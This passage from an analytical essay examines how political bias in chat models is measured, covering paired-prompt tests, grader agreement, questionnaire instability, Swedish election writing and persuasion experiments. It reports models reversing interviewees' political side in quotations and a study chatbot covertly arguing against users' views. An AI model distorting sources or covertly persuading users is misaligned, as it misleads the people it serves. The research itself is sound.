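These rows aren't directly comparable. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their judge, whereas Anthropic uses a Claude model. Grok's fall from 96% to 53% could therefore come from the new model, the new judge or the system prompt. Anthropic also changed how its grader handles answers in unusual formats for the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, which slightly shifted the scores of older models.

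The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is the cleanest, because Anthropic reported both in the same document and ran both without a system prompt. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user of one. The refusal rate also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%. Some of that gain may therefore come from the newer model writing essays that the older one refused to write for one side, which is a change in gatekeeping as much as in coverage.

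At a 99% pass rate, only about 14 of 1,350 pairs fail, so the test can hardly distinguish between good models. The prompts are also public, so a developer could train on them. Fresh prompts help check for this, and The Stochastic Parrot wrote 36 new mirror-image pairs. Judges from other companies passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with a 99% pass rate, but with so few pairs they are also consistent with a true rate of around 90%.

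The same site found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of an email request in 7 of 10 tries and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are the true rates, a tester who tried each version once would see the model treat them alike about a third of the time, which is a reason to repeat each prompt.

### Equally unhelpful to both

Two vague answers can be "similarly helpful", so a model can get a good even-handedness score without giving either side much. Phan and colleagues call this failure uniform caution, where a model looks balanced because it hedges everything. To detect it, they had a judge rate each answer on its own as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. GPT-5.5 averaged 76.3% on this scale and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 72.8%.

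Helpfulness Consistency is an average of separate ratings, so it doesn't measure consistency. If the three ratings count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that half-helps everyone averages 50%, and so does a model that fully helps the left and never helps the right. A tester needs both this measure, which shows how much a model helps overall, and Anthropic's, which gives an idea of the gap between the two sides.

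There may also be a trade-off between similar framing and helpfulness. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public even-handedness prompt, the models' framing of the two sides became more alike and their answers became less helpful, at roughly the same rate.

### What agreement between graders establishes

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded itself and its competitors in the 2025 test, so it may have favoured its own style. To check, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade the same 250 prompts. Sonnet agreed with Opus 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

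These percentages sound better than they are, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected from chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

Sonnet's verdicts matched those of Opus, another Claude model, better than they matched GPT-5's. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.76 between Sonnet and Opus, and 0.55 between Sonnet and GPT-5.

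Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model. For even-handedness, Sonnet's scores correlated with Opus's at above 0.99 and with GPT-5's at 0.86. Five of the six models scored between 89% and 97%, while Llama scored 66%, so the correlations mostly reflect whether both graders put Llama last. They are weak evidence that the graders would rank the other five in the same order.

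The published appendix, also titled *Measuring political bias in Claude*, is more informative because Anthropic staff read the pairs on which the graders differed. The graders' scores differed most for Llama. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer noted that the issue was complex but did not do the task. It also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude failed such pairs. The graders therefore disagreed on central cases of coverage bias, which the test is meant to detect, and Llama's 66% depends partly on Claude's stricter grading.

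For opposing perspectives, Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to match GPT-5's answers as closely as possible. The resulting correlation of 0.76 therefore offers little support for the percentages published at the original cut-off.

Agreement among the model graders shows that the instructions are clear enough for different models to apply in similar ways, and that the broad results don't depend on one grader. But the graders could still be wrong. Models that learned from similar text may all rate long answers, or the same side's arguments, too highly, and would then agree on the same mistakes. The lower agreement among people can be useful, because committed partisans see bias in different places, and a developer who wants both camps to accept its model's answers needs to know where they disagree.

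### Arguing both sides and then choosing one

The main objection to all these measures is that a model can argue both sides equally well and still favour one when a user makes it choose. Suppose a model writes equally good 400-word essays for and against cutting immigration. It is then asked a hundred times whether immigration should be cut, yes or no, and it answers no 95 times. This model passes the paired test even though it consistently opposes the cut.

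The objection is right about what an even-handedness score can prove, but it doesn't make the score wrong. A student who needs to argue the unpopular side of a debate benefits from equal help, whichever side the model would choose. A forced choice also removes the reasons and qualifications that a good answer would include, and models often decline to make one. The Stochastic Parrot found that, on its own yes-or-no questions, Haiku 5.5 declined in 7 of 24 responses and Sonnet 5.5 in 6. Both models declined on both sides of the same question.

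Users rarely ask for such a choice directly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Questions that could help people decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stands on an issue, were more common.

A preference would matter far more if it affected the wording of those ordinary answers, and a tester can't detect that from their length or depth. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs, but 38% when Phan and colleagues compared how it framed opposing topics, using a different scale and different prompts.

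## Statement bias in tone, framing and stance

Press researchers use the term "statement bias" for describing one side more kindly than another. Two answers can differ in this way even if they match in length and depth. In a model's answer, statement bias includes stance, tone and framing, which testers have to measure separately. Stance is the position an answer takes or implies for or against a policy or party. Tone is the respect, warmth or doubt that the wording conveys about each side. Framing is how an answer presents the problem, who caused it, which values apply and what would fix it.

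Suppose a user asks whether the country should raise the retirement age. Each of the invented answers below is slanted against raising it, but in only one way. This one is slanted only in its stance:

> A higher retirement age would save public money. It would also take years of retirement from people in physical jobs. Both points are serious. The country should leave the age where it is.

The next is slanted only in its tone:

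> People pushing for a higher retirement age claim it would save public money. Opponents point out that it would take years of retirement from people in physical jobs. Voters will have to weigh the two.

It takes no position, but "claim" casts doubt on one side's argument and "point out" vouches for the other's. The last is slanted only in its framing:

> The question is how much rest people should get after a lifetime of work. Supporters of a higher retirement age say the savings justify fewer years of rest, and opponents say they don't. Voters will have to weigh the two.

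A supporter might instead have asked how much younger workers should pay towards other people's pensions. Framing is the hardest of the three to detect, because every word can be neutral and people don't agree on which frames a fair answer would use. A stance classifier would miss the answers with slanted tone or framing, and a program that counts loaded words would miss the one that openly opposes the change.

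### Multiple-choice tests of political opinion

The easiest way to measure a model's stance is to give it a questionnaire written for people. A common choice is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The test converts the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Most studies that used it placed chat models on the libertarian left.

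According to Yoo and Shin's *Fair or Framed?* (2025), Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that such tests are a poor guide to what models do when they can write freely. The scores also depend on how the tester asks. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this by giving the test to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They varied the language, the instructions, the order of the options and the labels on the answers, with 300 combinations for each model and setting. They calculated the expected score from the probability the model assigned to each option.

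If $C$ is the score and $s$ is a particular way of asking, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_s\left(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\right).$$

The instability in a model's answers has two parts, its uncertainty when the wording stays the same and how far its average answer moves when the wording changes. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first part, but in the larger models the second part grew and the total stayed roughly flat. A tester who sets the temperature to zero and gets the same score every time may therefore miss instability that would appear if the wording changed.

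Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The order of the options can matter much more. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by reversing the options and labels and averaging the results, which puts such a model at the centre but makes a central score ambiguous. The smallest Gemma model, for example, scored near the centre because its answers had no detectable relation to the statements.

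The larger models still leaned libertarian left after this averaging. About 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers leaned that way on each axis, compared with 50% expected by chance. The instability is therefore a good reason to distrust exact scores, or a ranking of two models half a point apart, but a weaker reason to doubt the general direction. The tests covered only fairly small open models, so the numbers may not apply to large commercial assistants.

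Telling Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist mostly made it express much the same opinions more mildly. The share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21% on economic statements and from 57% to 26% on social ones. But the share of answers pointing to the libertarian left fell only from 71% to 64% on economic statements and barely changed on social ones. A tester who looked only at strength would have thought the instruction had made the model neutral.

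These tests also measure a willingness to agree. One set of instructions told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, these instructions raised their agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale, and with a statement about astrology by 1.2 steps. Astrology is not a partisan issue, so at least some of the increase was not political.

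Writing before choosing an answer may change the result. Qwen models scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian when they reasoned at length first than when they chose directly, although only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures.

### Stance in Swedish election writing

Most people ask a chat assistant to write something rather than to fill in a questionnaire. IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2026, therefore uses 3,916 templates drawn from real users' requests, such as "write a policy brief on X". A tester inserts an issue into each template and classifies the stance of the text the model writes.

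Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular voting advice applications, which match voters to parties, and added ten of their own. They combined the 107 proposals with 77 translated templates and wrote each request in neutral, positive and negative versions. This produced 24,717 requests for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. The models returned 146,350 usable texts. The other 1,952 were blank, and 1,720 of those came from DeepSeek.

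Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each text one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. It labeled 0.9% of the texts as refusals, so refusals were a minor source of slant here.

Each model's refusal rate in the table covers all requests. The other columns cover only the neutral requests and show the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts got the same label.

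| Model | Refusals | Neutral label on at least half | A supportive label on at least half | No label on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.2% | 77 | 7 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6% | 43 | 27 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 31 | 21 | 55 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.1% | 22 | 31 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.9% | 11 | 38 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.7% | 9 | 50 | 48 |

GPT usually wrote balanced text about the proposals, while Grok often argued only in their favour. No model mostly opposed any proposal. This is little evidence of a left or right bias, because some proposals would cut taxes and others would introduce a wealth tax, and a model that supports whatever it is given favours neither side.

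The requests may have encouraged this. The researchers' example of a neutral request asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites a case in favour. If many of the Swedish requests were worded that way, the models' "default stance" was partly a result of following instructions.

The scores on two proposals about gender support this reading. Bruinsma and colleagues gave "only pro" texts +2, "mostly pro" +1, neutral texts 0, "mostly con" −1 and "only con" −2, then averaged them without the refusals. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11, 1, 25, 17 and 20 texts in those categories, so its score was

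$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} \approx -0.46.$$

On one proposal, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which would undo an existing reform, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. The two proposals have opposite political leanings, but the other models on average supported both, while Grok took the conservative side each time.

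The differences between models are the study's best evidence of slant, because all six received the same requests and following instructions can't easily explain on its own why Grok differed. Grok also scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03, and it was more favourable than they were to deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children.

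The voting applications also record the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on a scale from −2 (complete disagreement) to +2 (complete agreement). Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the absolute distance between each model's score and each party's position over 97 proposals. A smaller number means a closer match. The table lists the parties from most left-wing to most right-wing.

| Party | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | Mistral | GPT | Grok |
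|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.79 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
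| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.74 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were numerically closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates, and GPT to the Centre Party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. With American issues and IssueBench's original design, however, every model leaned towards the Democrats.

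The distance measure has a flaw that makes even the numerical order doubtful. A model that mildly supports a proposal, at +0.2, is 1.8 from a party that completely agrees and 1.2 from a party that mildly disagrees, so it counts as closer to the party on the other side. A model that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 from every party, depending only on how often the party chose the strong options. Every figure in the table falls within that range. The Social Democrats may look close partly because they gave milder answers. Counting how often a model and a party were on the same side would have been a better test.

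The models usually followed explicit instructions about which side to argue. They argued against a proposal in 97% to 99% of the texts when told to, and in favour in 83% to 93%. A user who knows which side to argue can usually override the model's default stance.

The error rate of the study's classifier is still unknown because the researchers had not finished a planned human check of 540 texts. The labels also record only stance, so a text in favour of harsher sentences gets the same label whether it focuses on victims, public order or the authority of the state.

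### Altered quotations in news articles

Yoo and Shin studied stance and framing in news writing. They gave seven models ten invented interview statements on each of 31 American political topics, with the ratio of left to right statements ranging from 1:9 to 9:1. The models wrote 10,850 articles. GPT-4o then classified each article as left, neutral or right from its headline, quotations and narrative.

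Before writing the articles, the models had to choose between pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time, but 47% of its articles leaned right. This illustrates why a forced choice is a poor predictor of what a model will write. The interview statements evidently influenced the articles strongly.

Yoo and Shin compared how often a model sided with left-wing interviewees when most were right-wing, and with right-wing interviewees when most were left-wing. A version of DeepSeek-R1 sided with the left-wing minority 25 percentage points more often than with the right-wing minority. For GPT-4o, the difference was close to zero.

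When the statements were evenly split, only 11% of the articles were neutral on average. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the prompt described the model as a journalist with no obligation to be neutral. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt didn't cause the bias, because the split among left, neutral and right articles was uneven and varied between models. But to rule out an effect of the prompt, they would have needed to run the same test with a prompt that asked for neutrality.

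The altered quotations are harder to excuse because the prompt told the models not to distort what people had said. Between 33% and 38% of quotations still reversed the speaker's political side. The DeepSeek model turned right-wing speakers into left-wing ones in 67% of its reversals, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

A reversed quotation is an error whatever baseline is used to judge bias, and a reader without the original interview can't detect it. But GPT-4o did the labelling, and humans checked only 150 articles about immigration from one model, where their labels agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's. All seven models are now old, so current models may well reverse quotations at a different rate.

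### Words and sentiment

In a 2024 paper subtitled *What is said and how it is said*, Bang and colleagues separated content from style. According to Yoo and Shin, Bang's team found that models' political positions varied with topic and style of expression.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, measured tone more directly. Rozado had models write about 290 public figures, including American politicians, judges and journalists and the leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o-mini rated each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1) towards its subject. Chat models wrote more positively about figures left of centre than about those right of centre. Models with only pretraining showed a much milder tilt in the same direction.

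Averaging over many people is more reliable than comparing one Democrat with one Republican. But an accurate model could still write less warmly about one side if more of that side's figures had been involved in scandals.

Rozado also compared the models' vocabulary with speeches in Congress. He picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans used much more, such as "southern border" and "tax increases". Every chat model's writing was closer to the Democrats' speeches. As a check, he applied the lists to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias.

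Phrase counts can detect some framing. "Estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, and an earlier newspaper study found that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets differed in which term they used. But "gun violence" and "southern border" are different subjects, so the count also measures gatekeeping, meaning which issues a model raises. Rozado adds that the Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English.

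### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 people in the United States rate the slant of whole answers. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

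Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven companies. The hostile media effect does not easily explain this agreement, because it would lead Democrats to see a slant against their own side. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, so the size of the slant is less certain than its direction.

The readers' ranking of companies differs greatly from Rozado's, which averaged his measures of tone, vocabulary and policy recommendations with scores from political questionnaires. Readers saw the least slant in Google's models and the second most in those of Elon Musk's xAI. Rozado ranked xAI's Grok as the second least biased of 20 chat models and two of Google's Gemini models as the most biased. The two studies may have tested different versions of the models, and they also measured different things,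 so a claim that one company's model is the most biased means little unless it names the test used.

Readers' ratings don't show what caused the perceived slant. One answer from an Alibaba model called for abolishing the death penalty, included the claim that this "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning. They could have been reacting to the stance, the wording or the missing arguments, and a developer trying to fix the answer would need to know which.

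Telling the models to be neutral made readers see less bias, rate the answers as better and trust them more. The neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so some of the improvement may come from sounding neutral. Hall acknowledges that the answers readers see as neutral aren't always the correct ones.

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

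According to Yoo and Shin, Potter and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's political leaning could influence which side voters supported. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, liberal or conservative version of ChatGPT. Participants from both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean in its direction.

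Models that openly try to persuade have larger effects than many human efforts. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with human persuaders in live text conversations. Most of its experiments covered ten British policy questions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

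Tadepalli also argues that nobody has found comparable persuasion outside such studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology. One reason may be that the studies set participants up for a political conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the debating experiments. People who use a chat assistant for recipes and spreadsheets might get political answers from it only occasionally.

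In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

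Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

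The small estimate for the covert arguments is also imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. The true effect could then be zero or more than three times the estimate, though adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow the range. Even the top of that range is about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

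The effect may have been small because the covert chatbot had few chances to argue, while the open conversation was entirely about the issue being argued. Covertness itself is a less likely explanation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people were told before a conversation that the chatbot meant to persuade them, and were shown its instructions. This made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policies tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. If people resist more when they know the intent, hiding it should make a chatbot more persuasive, other things being equal.

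The experiment is good evidence that occasional slanted remarks don't have large effects, at least on one economic policy over eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about someone who spends an evening asking a model about a coming referendum, which is closer to the open conversation. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed people in opposite directions. A model with a consistent partisan slant would push everyone the same way, and even a 1-point shift could then decide a close vote.

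## Where existing evaluations fit the three kinds and where they do not

The case for organising tests of language models around the three kinds of press bias rests on four premises:

1. A model's answer selects material, allots space and evaluates the sides, as a news item does.
2. Testers can measure gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias separately.
3. The three kinds vary independently.
4. Together they cover political slant.

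If testers couldn't measure gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias separately, they could use the names to describe slant but not to test for it. If the three always rose and fell together, one test would be enough. If they missed some form of slant, a model could pass all three tests and still be slanted.

### How much of an answer the model decides

An answer to an open question such as "Should the country cut immigration?" resembles a news item in that the model selects the arguments, how much space each gets and the wording. But users often determine some of this themselves. The conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) accused ChatGPT of bias after asking it to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown, and then to explain. The one-word answer can show a stance, but it leaves no room for coverage of either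 party.

A length limit has a less obvious effect. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested leading models for The Washington Post and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The instructions capped answers at 30 words and asked for ninth-grade language. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the same instructions, then removed the instructions in steps. The last step also dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30% of each party's supporters took their side's supposed position.

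| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

A tight length limit turns a coverage decision into a gatekeeping one, because the side that would have got the second paragraph gets nothing. The limit doesn't explain why the missing side was usually the political right. Even under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments at least five times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones.

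The Post's format may bias all models in the same direction. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Similar training data could also explain this result. In either case, the first premise needs the condition that a tester can blame the model only for what the request left open.

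### What published tests measure

Some evaluations clearly fit one kind. *POW* (2025) used writing tasks to test which political positions models would voice. Most models seemed unable or unwilling to argue for the authoritarian left or the liberal right, which is gatekeeping bias. Stance tests belong under statement bias. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three political questionnaires, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Danish researchers tested chatbots' party preferences.

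For coverage, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal proportions of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise, so the baseline for each was one third. Centre-leaning material made up 4% to 22% of the output, and most models over-represented the right. Comparing only left with right could miss the shortage of centre-leaning material, because summaries that were 45% left, 45% right and 10% centre would look balanced.

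| Evaluation | What the tester scores | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Refusals to help with political activity | Gatekeeping |
| Damião and colleagues | Parties and issues mentioned | Gatekeeping |
| Minici and colleagues | News outlets cited | Gatekeeping |
| *POW* | Positions a model will voice | Gatekeeping |
| Schaul | Whose arguments appear | Gatekeeping |
| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | Shares of left, centre and right in summaries | Coverage |
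| Anthropic's paired prompts | Whether two answers are similarly helpful | Mostly coverage, with some of the others |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Stance of texts written on request | Statement |
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Answers to three questionnaires | Statement |
| University of Copenhagen | Party preferences | Statement |
| Rozado | Sentiment, vocabulary, policy advice and questionnaires in one ranking | Mostly statement, some gatekeeping |
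| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Slant that readers perceive | All three, combined |
| OpenAI | Five axes of bias | All three, plus treatment of the user |
| Phan and colleagues, Sentiment Consistency | Differences in rhetoric and framing | All three, combined |
| Phan and colleagues, Helpfulness Consistency | How helpful the answers are | None, because it measures a level |

Testers can therefore measure the three kinds separately, but several prominent evaluations don't. Coverage is the hardest to isolate because a grader who compares the quality of two answers will also notice a refusal or a sneer. Only a plain count of words or arguments keeps those out of the score.

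### Whether the kinds vary independently

The benchmark by Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, reports two scores for each model, so it looks like a good test of independence. It pairs 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as socialism with capitalism, Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and the grocery chain Whole Foods with the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Each pair appears in five forms of request, each with four judgments (good, bad, right and wrong), which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to argue that gun control is wrong, and the second asks it to argue that Second Amendment rights are wrong.

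For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads the two answers together and rates the difference in their rhetoric as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness rating described earlier. Higher is better on both. These models were current in May 2026:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
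| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

No frontier model did well on both scores, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup*. But nobody knows how two answers by a fair-minded human writer would score, so it is hard to say what counts as doing well. Some pairs may also be poorly matched. A model may describe the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes differently simply because the two men differ.

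Phan and colleagues describe two ways to pass one measure and fail the other. The first is the uniform caution discussed earlier. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, comes closest to this, scoring 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency and 24.4% on Helpfulness Consistency. Anthropic's even-handedness prompt moved Claude Opus 4.7 in the same direction, raising its Sentiment Consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowering its Helpfulness Consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%.

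In the second case, a model readily argues whichever side it is told to. Phan and colleagues expect it to score high for helpfulness and low for sentiment, because each answer manipulates the reader towards the requested side, but this doesn't follow from their definition. If a model attacks socialism and capitalism equally strongly and with the same manipulative techniques, its two answers are symmetrical and should pass. Grok 4.1 Fast came fairly close to that when told to "argue that" something was good or bad, scoring 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment. Such a model would fail only if it argued one side more skilfully or if the judge penalised manipulation in itself.

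Across the 25 models the team scored from major developers, the correlation between the two measures is about zero, or about 0.3 without Claude 3 Opus. This is poor evidence for the third premise, because Helpfulness Consistency measures a level, while the premise requires independence between two gaps, such as the gaps in help and framing.

Phan and colleagues also ran five of these models on Anthropic's paired prompts, which do compare the help each side gets, and the results point the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both tests, Grok 4.3 came last on both, and the correlation between the tests is 0.97. It falls to about 0.65 when Qwen3-14B, a small open model, is added. Six models is a very small sample, and GPT-5.5 judged both tests, so some of the agreement may come from how that judge scores answers.

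The choice of judge can change a model's rank. Phan and colleagues write that the ranking of models holds under different judges, but their figures only partly support this. Among the six commercial models they compared under all the judges, GPT-5.5 ranks third for Sentiment Consistency when it judges itself and last when Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge.

Two kinds of bias can also differ in size within the same set of answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* rescored the answers from its last set of conditions more strictly. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of them but failed to present right-leaning arguments substantively in only 21.1%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 29.5% and zero. A tester who checked only whether both sides appeared would have missed most of the slant. Claude still did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures, so the third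 premise seems truer of answers than of models. An answer can be fair in one way and slanted in another, but a model that does well on one measure seems likely to do well on others.

Results for stance and framing diverged more clearly, although both count as statement bias. Phan and colleagues made the models choose between policies and used the choices to place them on an axis built from simulated preferences of American politicians, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Grok 4.3 was at +3.0, Claude Opus 4.7 at −5.0 and GPT-5.5 at −8.0. Of these three, Grok 4.3 was nearest the middle in its policy choices but had the least consistent framing.

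### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI built its October 2025 evaluation from the faults it observed in its own models. The evaluation has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes such as parenting and gender roles, with the five versions described earlier for each topic. The grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five axes and gives an overall score, with lower scores meaning less bias.

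| Axis | What the grader looks for | Kind of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason | Gatekeeping |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate perspective or omitting others, unless the user asked for one side | Coverage and gatekeeping |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | Statement |
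| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement | None |
| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the stance in the prompt | None |

The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Refusals and invalidation were rare, while the other three faults were common in every model. No later run of the test appears to be public.

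OpenAI also applied the grader to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If 1% of answers were political, the rate of bias among those could be close to 1%. The company left web search out of the evaluation, so a tilt in the sources that ChatGPT cites would not affect the score.

MRC Free Speech America objected that OpenAI's idea of bias was too narrow and that neutral wording was enough to produce biased answers. MRC asked its shutdown question in a neutral tone but demanded a one-word verdict, which is a form of pressure. Its two prompts also can't refute an average over 500 prompts. OpenAI's five axes are broader than the press categories in one respect, because two of them concern how the model treats the person asking.

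### A newspaper does not answer its reader

Suppose a user writes that the country is "being invaded" by migrants and asks why the army isn't at the border. An escalating answer adopts the word "invaded" and adds more alarm. An invalidating answer puts the word in scare quotes and lectures the user about it. A newspaper can also alarm its readers or mock a party, but it prints the same text for everyone, and its writers don't know what any reader has just said. A radio host who takes calls is a closer comparison, but D'Alessio and Allen did not study phone-in shows.

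Escalation can be strong in a model that has almost no partisan tilt. Let an answer's lean run from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and suppose it averages $y_L = -0.5$ for liberal users and $y_C = +0.3$ for conservative ones. Then

$$a = \frac{y_C + y_L}{2} = -0.1, \qquad k = \frac{y_C - y_L}{2} = 0.4,$$

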